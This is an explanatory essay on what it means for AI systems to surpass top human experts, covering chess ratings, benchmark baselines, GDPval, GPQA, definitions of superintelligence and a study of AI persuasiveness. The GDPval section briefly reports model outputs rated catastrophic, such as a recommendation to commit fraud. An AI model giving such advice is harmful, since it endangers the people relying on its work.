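# What it means for an AI system to surpass top human experts

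## Why "better than the experts" is several claims

Statements that an AI system is "superhuman", "expert-level" or "better than the experts" compare the system's results with those of a reference group, such as practising radiologists or the entrants in one contest. They can mean that the system does better than the average expert, does better than every individual expert, or produces something that no expert has produced, and they can apply to one field or many. These differences matter least in chess, because chess programs (engines) pass every version of the test.

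Tournament chess players have an Elo rating, a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. The gap between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. A player rated d points below an opponent should average 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half. Players on the list of FIDE, the international chess federation, are serious enough to enter rated tournaments, and their ratings cluster around 1500, according to Lichess' *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (2025). Magnus Carlsen led the list in December 2026 with 2804, and ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) puts Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind him. The strongest chess engine, Stockfish, is rated about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines by playing them against each other. By the formula, a 1500 player would take about one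 point from Carlsen in 1,800 games, and Carlsen would take about one point from Stockfish in 130.

The 846-point gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is less reliable than it looks. Engines are rated mostly on games against other engines, and people on games against people, so the two scales are only loosely connected. Stockfish's rating also depends on the test. Banks, in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 3827 in Chess324, a variant with rearranged starting positions. That is 177 points above its rating on the main list.

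Nobody doubts that the best chess engines are stronger than the best humans, though. In 2014 Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated player in the world, played four games against Stockfish 5. In two he had help from an older engine, and in the other two Stockfish started a pawn down. Stockfish won each pair by 1.5 to 0.5. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could play evenly against the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time, or about seven seconds for the whole game if the champion had two hours. This is their estimate and not a match result, but it gives an idea of the margin.

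Stockfish beats the average rated player, the best one and everyone in between. ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players* put the number of active rated players at 297,286 in June 2026. The claim also holds for individual games, since a person who draws has matched the engine in that game without beating it. Grandmasters prepare their openings with engines, so part of what the field knows about chess now comes from machines. Players tend to cite the fortress as an exception. This is a position in which the weaker side can keep the stronger side from ever breaking through. Engines have had trouble recognising fortresses, though this may no longer be true.

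### Fields without a clear winner

Radiology is a more typical case. CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists in its test. It is true but nearly useless to say that CheXNet therefore beats 99 per cent of humans, since fewer than 1 per cent of humans are radiologists. The claim that it beats most radiologists is more interesting but weakly supported, because with only four in the sample, swapping one could move the share by 25 percentage points. The claim that it beats every radiologist is false, because one of the four did better. The writer Justis Mills, who uses this example, asks what to call a model that beats every radiologist except one savant, and whether the answer should change if the savant has retired or died. Whether a radiology model counts as better than the experts depends on such questions, which don't matter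 in chess.

Claims that an AI system is "better than the experts" differ in three ways. They may compare the system with the average expert, the best individual expert, or the frontier of the field, meaning the results, methods and knowledge that its members have so far produced and accepted. They may cover one field or many. They may also mean either that the system does better than the experts in total (aggregate superiority) or that it does at least as well on every question, task or case (per-item superiority). A further question is which of these claims a given argument for catastrophic risk from AI requires.

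### What a comparison has to fix

None of these questions can be answered until the claim specifies the field, the test items, the experts used for comparison, and the conditions under which the AI and the experts worked.

An AI system can beat top experts at only a restricted version of what they do. In 2019 a system from the AI company OpenAI beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a team video game in which each player picks a character called a hero. The match allowed only a small part of the game's heroes, so it didn't test the skill of picking and countering heroes from the full roster, which is a large part of what professionals know.

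The choice of items, meaning the questions, tasks, games or cases on which both sides are scored, can change the human result as much as the machine's. ARC-AGI is a benchmark of visual logic puzzles that most people find easy. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, average about 76 per cent on its training puzzles and about 64 per cent on its evaluation puzzles. An AI system that scored 70 per cent would therefore be below the average worker on the training puzzles but above it on the evaluation puzzles. The problem is worse for persuasion, which has no agreed set of items. Mills imagines a system that is superhuman at getting people to donate five dollars and subhuman at getting them to join a monastery. Its overall persuasion score would depend on how many items of each kind the tester included.

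The reference group also changes over time. FIDE's list gains about 3,500 new players a month, and Lichess found that the average rating fell by about one point a month as the list grew. An engine of fixed strength would rise relative to that average without playing any better. Ratings at the top change too. Carlsen lost almost 20 points in a single event in late 2026 and fell to his lowest rating since November 2010, as ChessBase reports, while the Stockfish release of September 2026 gained up to 44 points on its predecessor. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has an estimated rating of about 2850, which is above every active player in December 2026 but below Carlsen's 2014 peak of 2882. Whether Deep Blue was "better than the best human" therefore depends on whether the group contains people as they play now or as they played at their best, and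 on how far one trusts ratings across decades.

Headlines leave out the conditions more often than any other part of the claim. Mills separates them into two axes, strength and effort. Strength is how good the results are, and its levels run from beating an ordinary person to beating a typical expert, nearly every expert, and finally everyone alive, with percentiles as finer steps in between. Effort is what the results took to produce, from a negligible cost, through roughly what a person would charge, up to astronomical sums. Outdoing every living person for $10,000 a task is a different achievement from outdoing the average human for pennies, though both are impressive.

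His main example dates from around the start of 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5 per cent on 100 ARC-AGI puzzles, well above the 64 per cent of the average Mechanical Turk worker. Each puzzle cost about $3,000, roughly 600 times the $5 it costs to have a person solve one. The model tried each puzzle 1,024 times before settling on an answer. In total it produced 5.7 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. That is 57 million tokens per puzzle, or about 57 times the length of *War and Peace*. o3 was therefore above the average person on the strength axis but far behind on the effort axis. Scores and prices have both changed a great deal since, so the example illustrates the distinction but doesn't describe current systems.

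The number of attempts can greatly affect a system's score. Suppose a system solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, and something reliable, such as a proof checker, picks out a correct answer whenever one appears. With k tries, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.05, the system succeeds 5 per cent of the time with one try and about 96 per cent of the time with 64, even though it is no better at any single attempt. If people get one try and the machine gets 64, the scores reflect the rules more than ability. But if the machine's tries are cheap to run and a checker is available in real use, counting all 64 is fair, provided the claim states how many tries the machine had.

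The claim also depends on the time and tools each side has. In Nakamura's match, Stockfish played without its usual opening book and endgame tables, and Nakamura had an engine for half the games. CCRL's main list allows 40 moves in 15 minutes, adjusted for hardware relative to a particular desktop processor, as Banks explains. These conditions suit ranking engines against each other, but they differ from the ones under which Carlsen earned his 2804 rating. Tools matter for persuasion too. In an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which drew protests over its ethics, language models changed people's minds more often than most human commenters did, but the models had information from those people's post histories, which a human commenter would usually not have checked.

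How much the cost condition matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014), a reference page from a research group that studies the future of AI, separates AI that matches a person at any cost from AI that does so at human cost. It treats the first as enough for asking how people will respond to such a system, or whether it might seize resources illicitly. It treats the second as the relevant one for replacing workers, for very fast economic growth and for legitimate AI development speeding itself up. The page, last revised in 2022, also says that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a person, which suggests that the second would soon follow the first. The o3 result shows that the cost gap can be much wider, at least for a while.

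Surveys in 2016 and 2022 asked AI researchers when unaided machines could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers cost and breadth but doesn't specify which workers the machines must outperform. A machine that is better than a typical surgeon but worse than the best one would meet the standard for surgery if "human workers" means typical workers, but not if it means the best ones.

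### Notation

A little notation keeps the readings apart. Scores here run so that higher is better, and all of them assume stated conditions.

- s(x, i) is the score of agent x, a person or an AI system, on item i.
- S(x) is the mean of x's scores over all n items: S(x) = [s(x, 1) + … + s(x, n)] / n.
- S_mean is the mean of S(h) over all people h in the reference group.
- S_best is the highest S(h) of anyone in the group. The person who achieves it is the best individual expert.

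An AI system a beats the mean expert in total when S(a) > S_mean, and beats the best individual expert in total when S(a) > S_best. Beating the best expert guarantees beating the mean expert, because a maximum is never below a mean, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose three radiologists score 60, 88 and 92 per cent on a set of scans, so that S_mean is 80 and S_best is 92. A model that scores 84 per cent beats the mean expert but not the best. It also scores below the median expert, at 88, so two of the three radiologists outperform a model that is "better than the average radiologist". Anyone who compares a model with the "average" expert therefore has to say whether that is the mean or the median.

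Per-item superiority over a person h is a different condition, requiring s(a, i) ≥ s(h, i) for every item i. S_best is the highest average score that any one person achieves across the items. The combined human score is instead the average of the best human score on each item, so it is at least as high as S_best and usually higher.

### Good and Bostrom

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It is fairly clear from this that the machine must surpass even the best individual, and in every field. But Good compares the machine with one person at a time, so the definition does not require it to outdo a team or go beyond everything a field's members have produced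 together. It also does not specify whether surpassing someone at mathematics means solving more problems in total or doing at least as well on each one. Nor does it limit the machine's time or money, or say how large a margin counts as "far".

Good used his definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. This argument requires the machine to surpass people only at designing machines, not at all intellectual activities. Similarly, AI Impacts argues that the first machine to match people at every skill would be far better than them at many of those skills, and that predictions about such a machine may come true before any machine meets the full requirement.

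In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Even the strongest chess engine does not qualify, because it covers only one domain. "Virtually all" is weaker than Good's "all" because it allows people to stay ahead in a few domains, though Bostrom's definition does not specify how many or which. His comparison with "humans" is also vaguer than Good's, since it could mean the average human, the best human in each domain, or humanity working together. In a 1998 paper, Bostrom had referred more specifically to "the best human brains", and the more recent term "top-expert-dominating AI" also specifies the top human experts.

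Bostrom's definition sets no limit on effort either, and he did not intend one. He counts a mind that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster, as one form of superintelligence. On that view, getting better results by doing vastly more thinking counts as being superior. The organisers of the ARC-AGI prize took the opposite view and required the winning system to do well at low cost.

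## Doing better than the average expert

A system can be better than the average expert in three ways. Its average score can be higher than the mean of the experts' scores. Its average score can also be higher than the median expert's, so that it outperforms at least half of the group. Or the system can win more than half of paired comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two pieces of work on the same task, one by the system and one by an expert.

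The three often agree, but none guarantees the others. The radiology model in the earlier example beat the mean but lost to two of the three radiologists. Paired comparisons record who won but not by how much. Suppose an accountant's reports all score 80 out of 100, while a model scores 82 on seven reports and 60 on three. The model wins 70 per cent of the comparisons, yet its average is only 75.4. A client who mostly wants to avoid a bad report would be better off hiring the accountant.

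The median version requires S(a) > S_median, where S_median is the middle value of S(h) across the group. The third version compares a with a randomly drawn expert h on a randomly drawn item i. It requires W(a) > 1/2, where the win rate W(a) is the probability that s(a, i) > s(h, i), plus half the probability that the two are equal.

Whether testers compare average scores or judge pieces of work side by side depends mostly on the task. Exam questions have right answers, so scores are easy to average. A sales presentation has no natural score, and a judge will find it easier to pick the better of two presentations than to mark each out of 100.

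### Percentile levels

A percentile is more precise than "above the median". A system at the 90th percentile of a group outperforms 90 per cent of its members. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) use percentiles to define a scale called "Levels of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The scale also covers generality, the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level.

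The names on this scale can mislead. A system that outperforms 60 per cent of practising tax lawyers at tax law is called only "Competent", even though it is better than the average expert.

The comparison also depends heavily on who counts as a skilled adult. Morris and colleagues include any adult with the relevant skill, which for writing in English means everyone who is literate and fluent. A system at the 90th percentile of that group could still write worse than most journalists. They also don't apply this definition strictly in their own examples. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it draws better than most people, which compares it with the general population rather than with illustrators.

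A system's rating can differ by several levels depending on the group it is compared with. For example, a country might have 40 million adults, 200,000 qualified accountants and 5,000 accountants who specialise in international tax. Suppose a system answers international tax questions better than 2,000 of the specialists and worse than the other 3,000. Another 1,000 accountants, perhaps former specialists, also do better than the system, but nobody outside the profession does. The system is at the 40th percentile among active specialists, which is too low for "Competent". It is at the 98th percentile among qualified accountants, or "Expert", and at the 99.99th among all adults, or "Exceptional". The rule about relevant skill excludes the comparison with all adults, but it doesn't specify whether the skill is accountancy or international tax.

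In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, propose comparing systems with a wider group, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want to place a system within the range of ordinary human abilities such as attention, memory and reasoning, so it makes sense to include people without professional training. But if a profession's members make up less than 1 per cent of adults, a system at the 99th percentile of that sample could be worse at the profession's work than all of them.

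### Converting a win rate into a percentile

A percentile compares a system with people's usual standard of work, while a win rate compares single pieces of work. The two differ when quality varies from one piece to the next.

Suppose a system wins 75 per cent of comparisons against experts drawn at random. If neither the experts' work nor the system's ever varies, each expert either always beats the system or always loses to it. The system must then be better than 75 per cent of the experts, which puts it at the 75th percentile.

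Now let the quality vary, and assume that every distribution is a bell curve. Take the standard deviation of the experts' usual standards as the unit, so that the spread between people is 1. Let m be the system's lead over the average expert. Let w be the standard deviation of one expert's work around that person's own usual standard, and v the same for the system's output. Independent variances add up, so the gap in quality between the system's piece and a random expert's piece has mean m and variance 1 + w² + v². Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x:

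- win rate = Φ(m / √(1 + w² + v²))
- percentile = Φ(m)

A win rate of 75 per cent means m / √(1 + w² + v²) is 0.674. If w and v are both 0, m is 0.674 and the system is at the 75th percentile, as before. If variation within a person equals variation between people, and the system's output varies just as much, w and v are both 1. Then m = 0.674 × √3 = 1.168, and Φ(1.168) = 0.879, so the system is at about the 88th percentile.

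The percentile rises because chance pulls win rates towards 50 per cent. Weaker experts sometimes produce something good, and the system sometimes produces something poor, so a system that still wins 75 per cent of the time must rank above the 75th percentile. The correction lowers the percentile for win rates below 50 per cent and has no effect at exactly 50 per cent. Under these assumptions, any system that wins more than half of its comparisons is above the median expert. The assumptions fail for a model like the one with seven reports at 82 and three at 60, whose scores are far from a bell curve.

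### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies paired comparisons to a wide range of office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US GDP. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. OpenAI also looked for a history of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Professionals reported that the 220 public tasks took them an average of 404 minutes each.

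AI models received the same requests and reference files. Other experts from the same occupation then ranked the results without labels showing which came from a person. Each model completed every task three times, and three people graded each version, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

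Graders agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and graders made mistakes independently, each grader would be right about 82 per cent of the time. A model whose work was always better would then win only about 82 per cent of its comparisons. Inconsistent grading therefore pulls win rates towards 50 per cent, just as variable work does.

In the first results, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders rated 47.6 per cent of its deliverables as better than or as good as the professional's, so it fell just short of parity even when ties counted in its favour. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 70.9 per cent for GPT‑5.2 Thinking and described this as beating or tying "top industry professionals". An appendix separates wins from ties. The shares of ties and losses in the table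 are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins when no ties are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT‑5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 61.0% |
| GPT‑5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 67.6% |

GPT‑5.2 Thinking clearly won just under half of its comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win, its win rate is about 60 per cent, close to the 61 per cent it got when there were no ties. It beat the average recruited professional in the paired sense, but by less than the 70.9 per cent suggests. A 61 per cent win rate corresponds to the 61st percentile if nothing varies and to about the 69th if variation is equal throughout. The word "top" is harder to defend because, although the recruits were experienced and well regarded, OpenAI did not rank them within their professions.

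The most recent win rates against people seem to be from April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports that GPT‑5.5 won or tied 84.9 per cent of comparisons, GPT‑5.4 83.0 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3 per cent. If GPT‑5.5 tied as often as GPT‑5.2 Thinking did, its win rate would be about 74 per cent, counting each tie as half a win. That would put it between the 74th and about the 87th percentile of the recruited professionals, depending on how much the work varies.

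Later announcements no longer compare the models with people on these tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead reports results on GDPval-AA v2, which rates models against each other on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT‑5.6 Sol has 1,748 points and GPT‑5.5 has 1,494, so by the Elo formula Sol should score about 81 per cent against GPT‑5.5. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that adapted the test from OpenAI's tasks, rated the newer GPT‑6 Astra about 45 points below Sol. Sol is probably further ahead of professionals than GPT‑5.5 was, but these ratings can't show by how much, because no human work is rated on the same scale.

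The GDPval results suggest that, on self-contained computer work with complete instructions, people in an occupation tend to prefer the leading models' output to that of one experienced colleague. They don't show that a model could do the colleague's job. The tasks leave out work that depends on talking to people, on proprietary software or on extensive tacit knowledge. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42 per cent of their length on average, GPT‑5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. In the 2025 results, win rates were highest on tasks that take under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any single occupation.

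A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had further experts review the tasks that GPT‑5 lost. In about 29 per cent of their ratings, these reviewers judged the model's work bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic category, about 3 per cent of ratings, covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23 per cent of ratings, the reviewers thought the model's work was better after all. There is no matching count of bad work by the human professionals, so it is unclear whether they made fewer serious mistakes.

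Including the time and expense of checking the work also changes the estimates of speed and cost. GPT‑5 was 90 times as fast as the professionals when only its running time is counted. If an expert reviews each result and redoes the unsatisfactory ones, the estimated speedup falls to a factor of 1.12.

### GPQA

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists to be hard to answer with a search engine. Its human baseline is a mean score. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 per cent right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent, although they had unrestricted web access and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing would give 25 per cent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports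 that the expert score rises to 74 per cent after discounting errors the experts themselves identified.

AI developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. GPT‑4 scored 39 per cent when the benchmark came out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports scores of 96.0 per cent for Astra, 94.6 per cent for GPT‑5.6 Sol and 93.7 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

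The 96 per cent and the 65 per cent come from different sets of questions, so they cannot be compared directly. Diamond contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The two checkers therefore score 100 per cent on Diamond by construction, and a new expert's score would probably differ from 65 per cent too. Suppose experts have a 90 per cent chance of correctly answering each question in half of the original set and a 40 per cent chance in the other half, for an average of 65 per cent. Keeping only the questions that two experts both got right would select mostly from the easier half, and a third expert would then average about 82 per cent. Removing the questions that non-experts could answer has the opposite effect, leaving a harder set. A proper baseline for Diamond requires new experts to answer its 198 questions.

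Even so, 96 per cent is above all of these averages, which is good evidence that the best models beat the mean PhD-level scientist on questions of this kind. It is weaker evidence about the median, because an average doesn't show how scores are spread. If 56 per cent of the experts scored 96 per cent and the rest guessed, the mean would still be about 65 per cent. That pattern is unlikely for people with PhDs, but only individual scores could rule it out. The questions are also multiple choice, with four options each, so they don't test whether a model can find a research problem or run an experiment.

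### Weak or hurried experts

A common objection to all such results is that the people tested were less skilled than is typical of their profession, or worked under worse conditions than usual. Margondai and colleagues describe a clear example from medicine. Nori and colleagues (2025) tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and reported that it diagnosed 80 to 85.5 per cent correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20 per cent. But the physicians were generalists, the cases were unusually hard, and the rules barred them from using search engines or asking colleagues. A generalist with a difficult case would normally do both, or refer the patient to a specialist. The result may still show that the system is better at puzzling cases than a generalist working alone, but it doesn't show that the system is better than ordinary medical practice.

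The objection is weaker for GPQA. The rise from 65 to 74 per cent suggests that the experts made some careless mistakes, which more time or better incentives might have reduced. But the higher figure favours the experts, because a model's careless mistakes still count against its score. The leading models now score about 20 points above even that figure, which is a very large gap to attribute to haste.

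The complaint about hurried experts applies least to GDPval, because its tasks came from the professionals' real work, OpenAI paid them well, and the average task took most of a working day. Its screening could have selected people who are better than their profession as a whole, in which case the test understates how the models compare with the average professional. But people with time for a paid side project may not be typical of the most sought-after professionals.

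This matters less when the win rate is higher. Suppose that the recruits were on average half a standard deviation worse than their profession, and that the spread was the same in both groups. GPT‑5.2 Thinking would then drop from the 69th percentile to the 49th, and would no longer be ahead of the typical professional. GPT‑5.5, with the same assumption about ties as before, would drop from the 87th percentile to the 74th. It would still be ahead if the recruits were a full standard deviation worse, which would put the average recruit at only the 16th percentile of the profession.

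Margondai and colleagues also object that GDPval's graders agreed only to a limited extent, and that OpenAI both built the test and reported its own models' results. They conclude that the trend is informative but the level isn't, since people still won most of the comparisons. That was true against Claude Opus 4.1, but no longer true against GPT‑5.2, whose results came out before their paper. The objection to self-reporting still holds. A competitor's model came first in OpenAI's original results, which is some reassurance, but an independent group would need to repeat the comparison with its own professionals to settle the matter.

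Researchers also disagree about which tools people should have in the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work under the same conditions, including the same access to external tools, which is a sensible rule for comparing abilities. Morris and colleagues think the choice may depend on the task. To find out whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is who would otherwise be on the road. By the same reasoning, a hospital considering a diagnostic system should compare it with its own doctors, with their usual access to colleagues and reference works.

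Better recruitment and fairer conditions would give a more accurate picture of the typical professional, but they would do little to test a system against the strongest people in a field, because a small sample is very unlikely to include them.

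## Doing better than every individual expert

An AI system outperforms every individual expert if it outperforms the best one, so the condition is S(a) > S_best. This is harder to establish than outperforming the average expert, because a few dozen randomly chosen experts give a fair estimate of a profession's average but probably don't include its best member.

### Finding the best expert

If testers pick experts at random, each pick has a 99 per cent chance of missing the top 1 per cent of the profession. A sample of n experts therefore includes someone from the top 1 per cent with probability 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 4 per cent for 4 experts, 39 per cent for 50 and 95 per cent for 300. Even a sample of 300 has only a 1 per cent chance of including the single best person in a profession of 30,000.

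CheXNet lost to one of the four radiologists in its 2017 test, but even beating all four would not have ruled out, by the usual 95 per cent standard, that half the profession was better. If a share q of radiologists are better than the model, the chance that four random ones are all worse is (1 − q)^4, which is still 5 per cent when q is 53 per cent. Beating 300 out of 300 would lower the upper limit on q to 1 per cent, which is still up to 300 people in a profession of 30,000.

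Testers can do better by looking for the best experts instead of sampling at random. This is easy in chess, which ranks its players, but radiology has no such ranking, so someone would first have to run a contest to find the best radiologists.

A short test can make the best expert look better than she is, because the top score is partly luck. If 50 equally good radiologists each read 100 scans, with an 80 per cent chance of getting any one right, their scores will vary by about 4 points either way, and the highest will typically be about 89. A model with a true accuracy of 85 per cent would then seem worse than the best expert, although it is better than all of them. Testing the top scorers again on new cases corrects for this. Small samples of experts have the opposite effect, making the model look better than it is because they miss the best people.

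Suppose a model really does beat every radiologist except one savant. Mills asked whether it matters if she is working, retired or dead. While she works, the model is not better than every practising radiologist. Once she retires, it is, but it is still not better than every living person. After she dies, it is better than everyone alive, though not everyone who ever read an X-ray. If she scores 97 and the average of 30,000 radiologists is 80, her retirement lowers the average by less than a thousandth of a point. But it might lower S_best from 97 to 94, and a model that scores 96 would then exceed S_best without having improved.

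The right comparison group depends on the purpose. A hospital deciding who should read its scans only needs to consider radiologists it could hire. Someone who wants to know whether machines have passed the limits of human ability should count the dead savant, because she showed what a person can do. That evidence may be hard to collect, though, because she can't take a new test, so the model would have to read the same scans she read.

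### Top-expert-dominating AI

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt coined the term "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, for the point at which human intellectual work becomes obsolete. His definition sets several conditions:

- The AI strictly dominates top human experts. Matching the typical professional is not enough.
- It does so in virtually all cognitive tasks, meaning those that a person could do by remote work. This leaves out surgery and plumbing.
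- It finishes the tasks at least twice as fast.
- Its cost is within a factor of five of the human cost. If an expert charges $1,000 for a job, the AI may cost up to $5,000.
- The experts may use only the AI tools that were available by January 2023.

Without the last condition, which may look unfair to the experts, the comparison could become meaningless, because an expert who passed all her work to the AI would get the same results as the AI.

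The cost condition was originally stricter and required the AI to cost half as much as a person. Greenblatt dropped this requirement because such a system would push wages down and computing costs up until employers were roughly indifferent between people and AI, so even a system that had made human experts obsolete might not look cheap. He suggests, as one alternative, using the prices that earlier trends would have led to. The looser rule still excludes some impressive results, such as those of OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where it cost about 600 times as much as a person, or 120 times the limit.

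A commenter objected that the looser rule wouldn't make human work obsolete, since people could still be five times cheaper than AI at some tasks. This seems right if the AI only just meets the rule on every task. But AI abilities are uneven, so a system that only just qualifies in its weakest field would probably be far ahead in most others.

Another objection led Greenblatt to correct the definition. An engineer who has spent years running one part of the computer-chip supply chain knows that operation well. An AI might be able to take over her job after learning from her for a month, but not on the first day. Taken literally, the definition would not be met until AI systems had caught up with every such person, perhaps long after they had overtaken people at all the most important work. Greenblatt agreed that he had been unclear about this. He now means that an employer would strictly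 prefer the AI to any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience specific to the job.

This makes the standard more reasonable, because a brilliant human newcomer would also do worse than the engineer at first. But it's not obvious where narrow experience ends. A tax adviser's knowledge of one client's accounts is specific to her job, unlike her knowledge of international tax law. Her sense of how a particular tax office tends to rule is somewhere in between, and it may be a large part of why she is one of the best.

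The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a model for forecasting AI progress, uses a simpler definition of the term. The AI only has to at least match the top experts at nearly every cognitive task.

### How far ahead of the best

The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as a higher level than TED-AI. At nearly every cognitive task, the AI's lead over the best humans must be "2x greater" than the best humans' lead over the median professional. If B is the best human's score and M is the median professional's, the AI must score at least B + 2(B − M).

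In chess, for example, Carlsen is rated 2804. If the median professional is rated 2500, the rating required for the grandmaster title, the gap is 304 points. The rule then requires a rating of 2804 + (2 × 304) = 3412, which Stockfish exceeds at about 3650. If the median is instead 1500, roughly where FIDE's rated players cluster, the gap is 1,304 points and the required rating rises to 5412, so Stockfish falls short by more than 1,700 points. Stockfish passes only if the median is above about 2381.

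Most people on FIDE's list are not professionals, so the higher figure is closer to what the rule is meant to capture. But in most other fields, it is less clear who counts as a professional. The example also shows that, oddly, adding weaker people to the reference group makes it easier for a machine to beat the average but harder for it to count as superintelligent.

"2x greater" probably means twice as large, but a strict reader could take it to mean three times as large. With a median of 2500, that reading would make the requirement 3716, and Stockfish would just miss it.

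The rule also needs a scale on which a gap of a given size always means the same thing. Elo ratings work because a given gap always predicts the same result between two players. Exam marks work less well. If the median professional scores 60 per cent and the best scores 80, an AI would have to beat the best by twice that 20-point gap and score 120 per cent, which is impossible. If we compare error rates instead, the best professional makes half as many errors as the median one, so the AI would have to halve the best professional's error rate twice, from 20 per cent to 5, and a score of 95 would pass. The result therefore depends on the choice of scale, which the rule doesn't specify.

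### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) may be the most thorough test of AI systems against top performers. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and then rated it again. The software randomly assigned them an AI model or a person as the persuader, without telling them which. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

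They also recruited three groups of skilled persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median of about 10,000 career conversations. The third group was 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions and 11 continental champions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

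| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

These are averages, so they show that the AI models beat the average elite debater, not the best one. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for each person in their first two experiments. That gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part twice. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9.

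This is good evidence, but it is less direct than it sounds. Each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If the result of a single conversation varies by 20 points around a persuader's usual effect, the average of 18 is uncertain by nearly 5 points, which is as large as the AI's lead. To reduce the influence of luck, the researchers pulled each estimate towards the average of the person's group, a standard adjustment that also makes a real outlier harder to see. Without it, 3 of the 318 estimates were above the AI's by a nominally significant margin. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, so the three may well have been lucky.

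The researchers also calculated that a new person drawn from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the AI. They assumed that ability within each group follows a bell curve, so the calculation can't rule out a savant, who wouldn't fit that curve. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might be more persuasive than debaters.

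In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how persuasive each of their earlier conversations had been, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which was not statistically significant, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

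Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited its messages to close to the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of such claims predicted persuasiveness very well for both people and machines, whether or not the claims were accurate.

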